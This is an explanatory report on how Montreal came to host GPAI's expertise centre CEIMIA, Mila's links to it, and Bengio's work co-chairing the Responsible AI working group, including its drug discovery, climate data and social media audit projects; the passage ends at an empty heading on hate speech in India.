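# Yoshua Bengio, Montreal and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence

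## How did Montreal come to host a GPAI centre, and how is Mila tied to it?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body in which governments, advised by outside experts, work on the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Canada and France proposed it in 2018, and 15 founding members launched it on 15 June 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries, hosted GPAI's secretariat from the start, and the two merged their work in July 2024. GPAI now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Much of its expert work has run through CEIMIA, a non-profit centre in Montreal.

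Yoshua Bengio is one of the pioneers of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies most current AI. He founded Mila, the Montreal-based Quebec AI Institute, which grew out of a collaboration between the Université de Montréal and McGill University. According to Ibict, Brazil's institute for scientific information, Mila has more than 1,400 people and is one of three institutes central to Canada's national AI strategy, along with Amii in Alberta and Vector in Ontario. Bengio was Mila's scientific director when GPAI began, and he became one of the first two co-chairs of GPAI's working group on responsible AI.

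### The Canadian and French proposal

Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a plan for an international AI body in 2018. The news service Science|Business reported that they wanted to model it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations panel that helped establish a consensus on climate science. They worried that AI, for all its benefits, could lead to invasions of privacy, discrimination or even warfare. The body was first called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The two governments announced its mandate at a G7 conference in December 2018 and published its organisational structure in May 2019. The panel had become a partnership by September 2019.

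The climate panel influenced how GPAI is described. CEIMIA's *About us* still describes GPAI as assessing "the scientific, technical, and socio-economic information relevant to understanding AI impacts", which is very close to the panel's own mandate. The founders also said they aimed to bridge the gap between theory and practice in AI policy, and they expected the experts to run research and pilot projects as well as write reports.

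The United States initially opposed the group because it feared that rigid standards or regulations would hold back AI development. The Trump administration dropped its opposition only in May 2020, a month before the launch. Science|Business attributed the change to growing American wariness of a world shaped by China's view of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said that America should stand with countries that shared its values. The founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

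GPAI's members all formally endorsed the OECD AI Principles, the values and policy advice in a recommendation that the OECD adopted in 2019. Countries outside the OECD could also join. GPAI asked applicants to confirm that they endorsed the principles and to send a letter of intent signed by an ambassador or an official of ministerial rank. By March 2024, the partnership had 29 members.

### How GPAI worked before the merger

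GPAI's highest body was the Council, which included government ministers. A Steering Committee worked alongside it, and its duties included assessing membership applications. The Multistakeholder Experts Group, a plenary of experts from science, industry, civil society, governments and international organisations, met once a year. Between plenaries, the experts worked in four groups: Responsible AI, Data Governance, the Future of Work, and Innovation and Commercialization. Because GPAI started in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, its founders also asked for work on how AI could help fight the disease.

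GPAI had two kinds of support staff. A secretariat at the OECD served its governing bodies, the Council and the Steering Committee. The expert centres gave the experts operational and administrative assistance, according to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal. The Montreal centre supported work on Responsible AI and Data Governance. A centre in Paris, at the French computer science institute Inria, supported work both on the Future of Work and on Innovation and Commercialization. Individual members set up and paid for these centres, so Canada and Quebec, rather than GPAI as a whole, paid for the one in Montreal. In December 2023 the members appointed a third centre, at Japan's communications research institute NICT in Tokyo, to support work on generative AI.

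At the end of November 2020 the Responsible AI group had thirty expert members, based in 17 countries, and seven more specialists took part as observers, including one from the OECD. GPAI's founding members had designated the thirty experts, or UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had recommended them. Although governments had picked most of the experts, they did not speak for governments. The group's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* for GPAI describes them as acting "with full independence" once they had joined.

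The working groups' reports were advice and bound no government. According to the disclaimer in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, the text reflected the personal opinions of the experts involved and not necessarily the views of their employers, GPAI or its members. It also did not reflect the views of the OECD, since GPAI was then a separate entity. If a group recommended a law or a fund, a government had to choose to act on it through its own procedures. The experts could therefore publish proposals that 15 or 29 governments would never have agreed on line by line, though any of those governments could ignore them.

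### How the centre came to Montreal

Quebec had put money aside for an international AI organisation before Canada and France began work on GPAI. The provincial government's economic plan of March 2018 earmarked C$5 million for the agency Montréal International to set up such a body, according to the agency's *New measures to expand international talent pool*. Later government announcements describe the purpose a little more broadly, as creating such an organisation in the city or attracting one. Canada and France date their joint work on GPAI from June 2018. This order of events suggests that Montreal was already looking for an institution to host when GPAI came along.

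Montréal International is a non-profit organisation that promotes the economy of Greater Montreal, with funding from the private sector, the governments of Canada and Quebec, the metropolitan community and the city. Its *Services for international organizations* (2019) describes its mandate as attracting foreign investment, skilled workers, students and international organisations, which helps explain its role in the GPAI centre. It already had experience attracting international organisations. By 2020 the city had more than 65 of them, the largest concentration in North America after New York and Washington.

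On 6 September 2019, federal minister Navdeep Bains and Quebec minister Nadine Girault announced that Montreal would get the centre. The federal industry ministry, Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, set out the terms in *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019). The federal government promised up to C$10 million over five years, on top of the C$5 million that Quebec had already granted to Montréal International. The centre's mission was both ethical (human rights, inclusion, diversity) and commercial, as it was to study how Canada could get better at selling and adopting AI.

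Quebec also wanted its own voice, but a province cannot join a partnership of countries. The two governments therefore signed a memorandum modelled on the agreement that gives Quebec a place in Canada's delegation to UNESCO. According to *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent* (Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, 2020), Quebec could put forward scientific perspectives and recommend experts for the working groups as part of the Canadian delegation.

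Science|Business reported that the Canadian government had committed up to C$15 million, but a third of that was Quebec's. The federal share came out somewhat below its C$10 million ceiling. The Government of Canada's public register, *Grants and Contributions*, lists an agreement worth C$8,818,000 between the federal development agency for Quebec and Montréal International, for the operating costs of a new international non-governmental organisation in AI. The entry does not name the organisation, but the recipient, purpose and starting date of 9 July 2020 all fit the centre. The C$1.2 million difference does not necessarily mean that the federal government fell short of its commitment, because by June 2020 the governments were describing the C$10 million as support for both the centre and GPAI. The agreement was to end on 31 March 2025, but a later entry moves the end date to 30 September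 2025.

The ministers announced the centre's opening on 15 June 2020, the day GPAI launched. The centre started work on 9 July with Jacques Rajotte, a lawyer with long experience in international development, as interim director. Its English name was the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (ICEMAI), but it now uses its French acronym, CEIMIA, in both languages.

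The people who first governed the centre were largely those who had negotiated and paid for it. Montréal International's *Official launch of the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal* (2020) names the first board, which met on 13 July. Besides Rajotte, it had an official from Quebec's ministry of international relations, an official from the federal industry ministry, a vice-president of Montréal International, the policy head of the Montreal company Element AI, and Lyse Langlois, who directed OBVIA, a research observatory on the effects of AI that the Quebec government funds.

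CEIMIA's first large task was the annual meeting of GPAI's experts, which Montreal was to host in December 2020. The meeting took place online and became the first GPAI summit. CEIMIA later helped the host countries with the summits in Paris, Tokyo and New Delhi.

CEIMIA has stayed small. Its *Team and careers* showed a staff of ten in November 2026. Its *Rapport d'activités* for the year to March 2025 lists 18 member organisations, 87 project outputs since 2021 and more than 60 organisations that have tested or adopted those outputs. These are CEIMIA's own counts, and they depend on what it chooses to call an output or an adoption. The output total also differs slightly from the yearly figures, since CEIMIA had reported 50 deliverables in all by March 2024 and then 35 outputs for the following year, which makes 85. The figures are therefore a rough measure of activity. They do not measure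 effect, because an organisation that tried a tool once counts the same as one that still uses it.

### Mila's links to CEIMIA

Mila and CEIMIA are separate legal entities and are funded separately. Another Government of Canada entry shows that Mila has its own federal contribution under the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, a programme for the country's national AI institutes. CEIMIA's start-up funds came from a regional development budget and went through Montréal International.

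In the launch announcement, which Mila republished as *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*, the governments listed the Canadian bodies the new centre would work with: the federal government's advisory council on AI, Forum IA Québec and OBVIA. They did not present Mila as an institutional partner and mentioned it only as the institute that Bengio had founded and directed.

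Mila's tie to the centre began with Bengio, who co-chaired GPAI's Responsible AI group with Raja Chatila, a specialist in human-machine interaction at Sorbonne University in Paris. CEIMIA supported the group. In January 2022 Catherine Régis became co-chair alongside Chatila. Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal and, as Mila (2022) notes in its account of that year's GPAI summit, an associate academic member of Mila. Bengio and Régis both came from Mila's community, but their posts belonged to GPAI, not to Mila or CEIMIA. CEIMIA counts 14 Canadians, seven of them from Quebec, whom governments appointed or fellow experts elected to GPAI up to March 2025, and Bengio and Régis are among them.

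Mila's ties to GPAI also included work on projects. Bengio and colleagues from Mila wrote reports for a GPAI project on drug discovery, and CEIMIA later ran a project with Mila on gender equality and diversity in AI. The second project was a closer tie because Mila took part as an organisation, not just through individual researchers.

CEIMIA and Mila also met at public events, partly because one of the five objectives in CEIMIA's 2021 strategic plan is to showcase the AI communities of Quebec and Canada. For the Tokyo summit of November 2022, CEIMIA organised a delegation that included Mila, the Vector Institute and several Canadian companies. (CEIMIA's *Activity Report*, which covers the period to March 2024, gives the delegation's size as 14 institutions in one place and 16 in another.) Mila's people also took part in the programme. Régis presented the working group's annual report, Allison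 Cohen spoke about drug discovery and Benjamin Prud'homme joined a panel on gender equality.

The first ALL IN conference, held at Montreal's convention centre in September 2023, drew more than 2,300 people from 20 countries. CEIMIA co-founded the conference and organised its eight sessions on responsible AI. Mila was a presenting partner, together with Scale AI, the Montreal-based innovation cluster for AI in supply chains. This kind of collaboration is limited, and CEIMIA has it with many other organisations too.

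CEIMIA has member organisations as well as a board, and formal membership would be a stronger tie, but there is no written confirmation that Mila is a member. Mila would fit, since the members come from the public, private and academic sectors and CEIMIA's mission includes building connections with national AI institutes. CEIMIA's annual reports count 19 members in March 2024 and 18 a year later, but show them in a figure without naming them in the text. *Network and partners* has no names in its text either. Mila's joint projects with CEIMIA don't show that it is a member, because CEIMIA has had hundreds of project partners and fewer than twenty members.

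Nobody from Mila sat on the board in July 2020, March 2024, March 2025 or November 2026. The early officials had left by 2024, and the new directors included people from Duke University and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. Marc-Etienne Ouimette, who was Element AI's policy head when he sat on the first board, was still a director in March 2024. By then he was the board's president and worked for Amazon's cloud business. Langlois of OBVIA is the only director who was on the board on all four dates.

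CEIMIA's board has one connection to Bengio, though not to Mila. Its March 2025 list of directors gives Philippe Beaudoin's position as senior research director of LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded. Beaudoin was already on the board a year before that list, as co-founder and chief executive of a company called Waverly, and moved to LawZero while he was a director. He was still on the board in November 2026.

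## What did Bengio do as co-chair of the Responsible AI working group?

In the summer of 2020, Canada and France invited Bengio and Chatila to lead the Responsible AI group. The two wrote that September, in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI*, that they had accepted without hesitation. Bengio held the post for about eighteen months. Much of the job was organising other people's work. When Régis took over from him, she told Mila that she would lead the plenary meetings, suggest projects, oversee the make-up of the subgroups and publicise their progress. Bengio also co-led a project on drug discovery, where his personal contribution is easiest to see.

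### The members and their mandate

Academics made up 63% of the thirty experts in November 2020. Another 17% worked for companies, 13% for non-profits and 7% in the public sector. Fourteen had a technical background, and the other sixteen came from the social sciences, the humanities and related fields. The few industry members included Francesca Rossi of IBM, Pushmeet Kohli of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took part as an observer. He had argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that people could lose control of advanced AI.

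The co-chairs wanted fewer academics and more people from the Global South. The group grew to 35 experts in 2021 and 64 in 2022, but its balance hardly changed. According to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022), 65% of members then came from science and only 10% from industry.

The group's mandate was to foster the responsible development, use and governance of "human-centred" AI in line with the UN Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health, education and climate. The mandate therefore covered promoting good uses of AI as well as preventing harms. In their September post, Bengio and Chatila said they hoped to help set up international mechanisms by 2022 or 2023 to match needs with expertise and funding.

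### The first six months

The group met five times between 31 July and 16 November 2020. At the second meeting the members decided to start with a review of what others were already doing, to avoid duplicating it. They put the review out to tender in September and received nine bids. A steering committee of nine volunteers, including Chatila and Régis but not Bengio, chose The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The Future Society had about eight weeks to complete the review.

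The Future Society's *Areas for Future Action in the Responsible AI Ecosystem* (2020) started from a catalogue of 214 initiatives, ranging from ethical guidelines and technical standards to applied projects. The team scored each one from 0 to 5 on its potential to contribute to GPAI's objectives and on its diversity and inclusiveness. Sixty-four initiatives scored at least 7 out of 10, and the team then scored those on effectiveness and maturity as well. Thirty-five had a combined score above 15 out of 20. The team removed those that too closely resembled a higher-scoring one, which left 30 "promising" initiatives.

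This was a quick way to find possible partners, but it showed little about what works, because most of the initiatives were still under way and the team mainly scored their plans, staffing and activities. The catalogue was also geographically uneven, with over 58% of the entries from Europe and North America and 1.4% from Africa. The Future Society acknowledged that the languages and backgrounds of its staff and the group's members had probably contributed to this.

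The review ended with nine recommendations to GPAI:

1. Set up a regular process for choosing the most pressing global issues.
2. Create committees to work on those issues.
3. Agree on common definitions and measurements of responsible AI.
4. Develop a method for assessing the impact of AI systems.
5. Create a further committee on governance.
6. Help existing initiatives to coordinate.
7. Train policymakers to govern AI.
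8. Spread good practice on diversity and inclusion.
9. Work with international organisations to hear from marginalised groups and the Global South.

In their own report that November, the co-chairs singled out the two recommendations on committees and the one on diversity as especially pertinent. The Future Society's review mostly backed a plan for committees that the co-chairs already had. Bengio and Chatila had raised the possibility with the members on 5 October, three days after the consultants first met the steering committee and three weeks before the consultants presented a draft. The Future Society also credits the group with choosing the first four topics.

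### From five committees to three projects

On 8 November 2020 the co-chairs asked the members which of five committees they wanted to join. Four each had a subject tied to one of the UN goals: drug discovery and open science, climate change, education, and the governance of social media. The fifth was to work across all of them on how to govern AI, including ways to certify and audit AI systems.

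A year later the group had two projects of its own, one on AI and the environment and one on social media. It had narrowed the list after talks with GPAI's Steering Committee and Council, according to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021). It shared a third project, on drug discovery, with a subgroup on AI and pandemic response that it had formed in July 2020 at GPAI's request. Education and governance did not become projects that year. Bengio and Chatila wrote only that "prioritisation is hard" and that they would set out a broader vision in 2022.

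Bengio was a member of the climate and social media committees, which other experts led. He co-led the drug discovery project with Alice Oh, a computer scientist at the Korean university KAIST who also co-chaired the pandemic subgroup.

### AI for public-domain drug discovery

The project started from a problem in the market for medicines. Bringing a drug to patients can take ten years or more and cost between one and three billion dollars, so companies work on drugs they expect to sell well. Doctors reserve new antibiotics for patients whose infections resist the older drugs, because wide use would breed resistance to the new ones too. This is good medicine, but it usually keeps sales low, and most pharmaceutical companies have stopped looking for new antibiotics.

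The harm to society is far larger than the lost sales. *Artificial Intelligence for Public Good Drug Discovery* (Cohen and Layne, 2021) cites an estimate that drug-resistant infections could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. They already killed 35,000 a year in the United States. Drugs for diseases that mainly affect poor countries have a similar problem, since the people who need them can't pay much. Between 2000 and 2011, diseases that the industry largely ignored made up 11% of the global disease burden.

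Allison Cohen and Elliot Layne wrote both of the project's reports, the second under Bengio's supervision. Cohen managed applied AI projects at Mila, and Layne was a doctoral student in computer science at McGill. For the first report, an international group of more than 25 specialists in fields such as machine learning, medicine and patent law met about once a month from May to September 2021.

#### Where AI comes in

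Cohen and Layne describe a cycle of prediction and experiment. Researchers train a model on molecules whose properties they already know, such as how toxic they are or how strongly they bind to a target in a bacterium. The model then estimates those properties for untested molecules, and a second model can propose new ones. A laboratory tests the best candidates, the researchers add the results to the training data, and the cycle starts again. Over many rounds, a varied batch of candidates can be more useful than the single best guess because the model learns more from it. This was close to Bengio's own research, and the report cites a 2021 paper he co-wrote on generating diverse candidates in this way.

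There was already some evidence that AI could help. In 2020 researchers used a neural network to find halicin. Cohen and Layne call it one of the first new antibiotics in fifty years to work against gram-negative bacteria, which are especially hard to treat. But halicin was a laboratory discovery, and AI doesn't remove the need for clinical trials or create a buyer for the finished drug. Cohen and Layne accepted this, so most of their proposals concern money and institutions.

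The other obstacle was data. A model has to learn from failures as well as successes, but companies keep their results secret and scientists seldom publish failed experiments. The report therefore set out three ways to reward a company for sharing:

- A new legal right would let others use the company's data freely, but would entitle it to a fair royalty on any profitable product that came of it.
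- The company would receive only public credit, as academics do, and governments would pay more for the original contract to make up for the lost income.
- Governments would judge afterwards how much the data had been worth to public health, and pay accordingly.

All three have drawbacks. With a royalty, someone has to work out how much one dataset contributed to a drug that drew on many. Public credit costs the government more at the start, and payment afterwards leaves the company unsure of what it will get. Cohen and Layne recommended studying the options further. In the meantime, they wanted governments to require data sharing, with privacy protections, in government-funded contracts.

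#### The recommendations

The 2021 report made seven recommendations. The working group's 2022 report repeated six of them and left out the study of incentives for data sharing. The six asked governments to:

1. fund academic research on AI for drug discovery, especially where companies have too little reason to invest;
2. build up AI skills among the people and organisations that develop drugs;
3. set up procurement programmes that turn academic prototypes into working development pipelines and finished drugs;
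4. pay for clinical trials of promising drugs when the market won't;
5. coordinate all of this internationally, so that poorer countries get the know-how and can buy the drugs cheaply;
6. create a permanent international non-profit, or use an existing one, to coordinate the work and manage jointly funded projects.

The procurement programmes were the most specific part of the plan. A government would cover some of each company's research costs, let several companies try different approaches at once, and promise a reward for good results. This would lower a company's risk at the start and give it an incentive to succeed, which the market for antibiotics does not do. The sixth recommendation was the most ambitious, because it needed many governments to pay into one body for years.

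#### What industry and governments said

In 2022 the project team took its proposals to governments, companies, investors and international health organisations. *AI for Public Good Drug Discovery* (Cohen and Layne, 2022) summarises the replies by sector but gives no names or numbers of respondents, so it is hard to tell how widely each view was held.

Antibiotic resistance was among the G7 countries' top three priorities, and their finance ministers had committed to supporting drug research. Cohen and Layne took this as a sign that money might be available. But the working group's report for that year described governments' knowledge of what AI could do in this field as introductory.

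Companies said that existing open datasets were often out of date, of poor quality or wrong for the task, so a new drug company had to make its own. Opening up existing data, as the plan proposed, would therefore not be enough, but the 2021 report had also asked for grants to build better datasets. The companies added that government investment was vital to cover start-up costs, because venture capital investors wanted returns sooner than drug research could provide them.

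The health organisations complained that countries in the Global South often contributed data but got no share of the benefits. The organisations also found it difficult to coordinate donors, which would have been the proposed non-profit's job.

The team then proposed a more modest plan, a "moonshot" that would connect existing non-profits, such as the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, with AI specialists in universities and companies. The team would first look for support in Canada while talking to possible partners abroad, and would run a pilot once it had enough international backing. It was also considering a Canadian version of BARDA, the US agency that funds the development of vaccines and drugs for health emergencies.

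#### Did any government act?

Cohen and Layne's October 2022 report names no government that had adopted a recommendation. It cites the G7 finance ministers' commitment as a reason for optimism but does not credit the project for it. The working group then left drug discovery out of its plans for 2023, when it continued the environment and social media projects and proposed three new ones. On an undated project page, *Artificial intelligence for drug discovery*, CEIMIA still invites partners and describes the international non-profit as yet to be created. The project produced a detailed proposal and a round of consultations, but these documents give no sign that it led to a fund, a procurement programme or a new drug.

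### The handover to Régis

Mila announced Régis's appointment as co-chair on 27 January 2022 in *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022). Her term was to run until 2024. She had belonged to the group since it began and had sat on the committee that chose The Future Society.

Neither Mila's announcement nor its interview with Régis gives Bengio's reason for stepping down. Chatila stayed on as co-chair, so the two men's terms did not end together. Bengio remained involved in GPAI. In November 2022 he was still a member of the working group and still co-led the drug discovery project.

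Régis was still co-chair in December 2024, when she became co-director of the new Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, according to Mila's *Catherine Régis Appointed Co-Director of the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2024).

### How far was this AI safety work?

Very little of Bengio's work as co-chair was about AI safety, if AI safety means keeping powerful AI systems under control and preventing catastrophes. In the 2020 report, the co-chairs listed safety as one of several measures for auditing AI systems, along with accountability, transparency, fairness, human rights and equity. The auditing work was meant for the governance committee, which did not become a project in 2021. The group did not discuss loss of control or catastrophic risk from AI in its 2020 or 2021 report.

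The Future Society's review came somewhat closer. Its 30 initiatives included the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference and have a section on longer-term issues, and a programme on safety-critical AI whose first priorities were healthcare, finance and self-driving vehicles. The review also suggested measuring whether a system behaves as expected, avoids extreme solutions and can explore a problem safely, all of which technical safety researchers study. But these suggestions were part of the recommendation on common measurements, which was not one of the three the co-chairs picked out.

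The drug discovery project dealt with catastrophic risk from disease. Cohen and Layne called infectious agents a "potentially existential risk" to humanity. They called for open data, but said scientists should not publish the make-up of dangerous microbes, or the mutations that would make a virus worse, because someone could use the information to do harm. Safety researchers now worry about AI and biological weapons for much the same reason, but in 2021 the project focused on what scientists published and treated AI mainly as part of the solution.

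Bengio's priorities changed publicly in 2023. That March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. If he held the longer estimate in 2020, it would help explain why he spent his time on antibiotics. It can't be the whole explanation, since he was one of thirty experts and the group's mandate emphasised the UN goals. People who knew the arguments about control were also present, including Russell, who attended as an observer.

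Bengio now works mainly on these risks. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and its second edition came out in February 2026. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, which is trying to build AI that can explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The OECD's undated profile, *Yoshua Bengio*, also lists him in the organization's Expert Group on AI Futures.

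## What did the working group's reports propose, and what came of them?

Besides drug discovery, the Responsible AI group's reports from 2021 to 2024 covered climate change, social media, AI-generated content, gender equality, pandemics and the algorithms that governments use. According to GPAI's report for 2022, the group had noticed a pattern in its projects, in which a team defined the problem in the first year, studied it in more depth in the second, and looked for partners to put something into practice in the third. The climate and social media projects started while Bengio was co-chair and had the most time to reach that third stage.

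### The climate roadmap

The climate project's first report was released in November 2021 at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Its lead authors came from Climate Change AI, an international non-profit, and the Centre for AI and Climate, a British organisation. One lead author, David Rolnick, was a Mila professor, and Mila's *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight against Climate Change* (2021) notes that another Mila researcher, Sasha Luccioni, contributed. Bengio was not an author, but he called the report "urgently needed" in a comment for Climate Change AI's *Climate Change and AI* (2021), which announced the launch.

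The argument for government action started from a market failure. Polluters don't pay the full cost of their greenhouse gas emissions, so companies have too little reason to develop AI that would reduce them. Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change and AI*, made 48 recommendations, in three categories:

- **Support useful applications (19 recommendations).** Governments should open up data on energy, transport and land use, judge research proposals by their likely effect on the climate, and put AI experts in climate policy teams.
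- **Reduce AI's own harm to the climate (4).** Governments should not fund uses of AI that work against climate goals. They should buy AI services only from companies with a net-zero target that includes their suppliers' and customers' emissions.
- **Build capacity (25).** Governments should train officials, lend AI specialists to industries such as energy, set standards for measuring AI's emissions, and pool data and research money with other countries.

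The second category is short, but the report did not treat the problem as small. It distinguished the energy and hardware that AI needs from the emissions caused by how people use it. A targeted advertising system, for example, could use little electricity and still raise emissions by getting people to buy more. Several of the capacity recommendations were about measuring such effects, which governments would have to do before regulating them.

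The evidence came from consultations and 13 case studies. Britain's electricity system operator had used AI to double the accuracy of its demand forecasts, which makes it easier to run a grid on wind and solar power. The American company Fero Labs helped steelmakers use up to 34% less of certain mined ingredients. These cases are good evidence that AI can help with particular tasks, but weaker evidence for the policies, since the authors did not compare countries that had adopted a recommendation with countries that hadn't. The project's leaders, Chatila and Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society, wrote in their foreword that the report was "not a delivery plan".

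The project produced more practical material in 2022. It worked with the OECD on ways to measure the environmental footprint of AI computing, and found that the figures for AI were hard to separate from those for computing in general. It also wrote a self-assessment for electricity companies, many of which were not ready to use AI, and began a report on biodiversity.

### Weave

Weave, a free platform for British electricity data, is the clearest case of a government paying for something the roadmap recommended. CEIMIA developed it with the Centre for AI and Climate, and says the UK government contributed more than £1.2 million.

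Clutton-Brock and colleagues had identified data as one of the main obstacles. Researchers often spent a long time finding out which datasets existed and whether they could use them, and cleaning and labelling the data could make up 70–80% of the work on a machine learning project. The roadmap therefore called for data portals and common standards. It suggested that better standards for sharing demand data would help others copy the British grid's forecasting method.

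Weave's data comes from smart meters, which record a home's electricity use every half hour. The companies that run the local networks add up the readings for all the homes on a feeder, the low-voltage cable that supplies them. This hides each household's use but still shows how demand varies from place to place. *Weave Half Hourly Energy Consumption*, a page by the network company SSEN, gives the coverage as 100,000 feeders and two million meters from four companies, or about 20 meters per feeder. Weave's software converts the data into a common format and puts it online.

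CEIMIA reported in 2025 that the platform held more than two billion rows of data, that people in over 40 countries had downloaded some of it, and that participants at hackathons at Columbia University and the UK prime minister's office had used the platform. *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) uses Weave as one of its datasets for comparing forecasting models. The British innovation centre Energy Systems Catapult credited Weave with inspiring the software behind *UKPN aggregated smart meter usage*, a dataset it released in January 2026.

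These uses are mostly research, and none of these sources includes an estimate of how much carbon Weave has saved. Its future is also uncertain. The code repository, described in the Centre for AI and Climate's *Weave* (2024), had only one new commit in the year before May 2026, and a single developer had written all 133 commits. The data can keep flowing without new code. Energy Systems Catapult now runs a similar publicly funded platform, SENSE, with smart-meter data from five network companies.

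The roadmap probably wasn't the only reason that Britain paid for Weave. The government was already interested in opening up energy data, and the roadmap had praised the UK's Energy Data Taskforce as a model for other countries. Peter Clutton-Brock, the roadmap's first author, had also co-founded the Centre for AI and Climate, so the people who made the recommendation could help carry it out.

### Do recommender systems lead people to harmful content?

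A recommender system chooses which posts or videos a social media user sees, and learns from how the user responds. But the user can only respond to what the system has shown. If someone watches one angry political video, the system may offer more, and the person's later viewing looks like a stronger interest in angry videos. Computer simulations show that this feedback can push users towards a narrow range of content.

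Whether it happens on real platforms is harder to establish. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research and found mixed results. One study of nine Western countries found that internet use had grown at similar rates in all of them, but hostility between supporters of different parties had increased since 2000 only in the United States, Canada and Britain. This suggests that the internet was not the main cause. Another study tracked the browsing of paid volunteers and attributed only a small share of far-right viewing on YouTube to the site's recommendations. But the researchers' software recorded the pages people visited and not the recommendations they were shown, so the researchers had to infer what effect the recommendations had.

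The basic problem for outside researchers is that they can observe users but can't change the recommender system. In an invented example, they compare 10,000 people who often click on recommendations with 10,000 who rarely do, and find that 300 of the first group and 100 of the second have watched extremist videos. Recommendations might have tripled the risk, or they might have had no effect. The figures would be the same without any effect if 7,500 of the frequent clickers and 2,500 of the others were already interested in extremism, and 4% of people with that interest watched such videos while nobody else did.

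#### A comparison inside the platform

Social media companies can avoid this problem because they control which users see which version of the system. They already run experiments comparing versions, mainly to find out which keeps users more engaged. Knott and colleagues wanted governments to persuade companies to measure exposure to harmful content in the same experiments.

For example, a company might randomly assign 200,000 users (an invented number) to one of two versions of its recommender system, then count how many in each group open extremist content within a month.

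| Invented example | Current version | Changed version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Users who open extremist content | 1,200 | 900 |
| Share of users | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The company assigned people at random, so both groups should contain about the same proportion of people who were already interested in extremism. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.012 × 0.988 / 100,000 + 0.009 × 0.991 / 100,000), or about 0.046 points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.39 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the current version leads about 300 more people in every 100,000 to extremist content than the changed version.

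A government could learn from the experiment whether a change to the recommender system made a difference, which it could not learn from any of the outside methods. The experiment would not show that those 300 people became extremists, or what would happen over several years. It also depends on software that can recognise extremist content. Knott and colleagues argued that companies would not have to reveal their code or users' personal data, and that the study would not alter anyone's experience, because the companies were running such trials anyway.

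### From New Zealand to LinkedIn

New Zealand was the test case. After a white supremacist carried out a mass killing in Christchurch in 2019, the country helped found the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies committed to eliminating terrorist and violent extremist content online. The GPAI team chose this kind of content because companies had already agreed to act on it and shared a database of examples.

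The team also consulted New Zealand communities about what should count as harmful. It wanted each country's communities to lead in defining "harmful", and the people who suffer most from hate speech to have the most say. By November 2021 the New Zealand government had invited one social media company to take part in a study, according to GPAI.

Talks with several companies followed in 2022. The project's second report, *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, summarised these talks and recommended ways to improve them. Companies had mostly sent lawyers and policy staff, but the team wanted to speak to the engineers who ran the experiments. The report also suggested that an independent regulator could coordinate future pilots.

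In September 2022 the leaders of the Christchurch Call announced a scheme with the governments of New Zealand and the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that New Zealand and Microsoft would fund the scheme, which would take nine months. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. GPAI welcomed the scheme as a pilot "of the kind we advocate". New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, said in a statement reported by the journalist Lucy Craymer that the scheme would not answer every question about algorithms but would give researchers better access to data.

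The first phase ended with audits at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the video platform Dailymotion. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* explains the method. The data stayed on the companies' servers, and outside researchers submitted analyses for approval. The researchers received only the results, after separate software from the OpenDP project had added protections for individual users' privacy. According to OpenDP, LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of data to these queries.

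The researchers found that Dailymotion gave 75% of its recommendations to the top 10% of its videos, and that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. They also studied how LinkedIn distributed job advertisements across industries and how different Dailymotion algorithms handled sexually suggestive content.

This was a considerable technical success, since outsiders studied two working recommender systems without seeing anyone's personal data. But the findings that OpenMined reports describe what the systems recommended, and don't answer the original question of whether recommendations moved users towards violent extremism. OpenMined does not mention an audit at Twitter. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) reports that the participants wanted to expand the work into a global research network.

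CEIMIA's *Governance and Human Rights* reports that the GPAI team had met "some challenges" in piloting its plan for outside researchers to work within a company. The team then turned to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to undergo audits and give approved researchers access to data. This was a sensible change, because the team had spent two years asking companies to cooperate and the new law could oblige them to.

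#### Labelling hate speech in India

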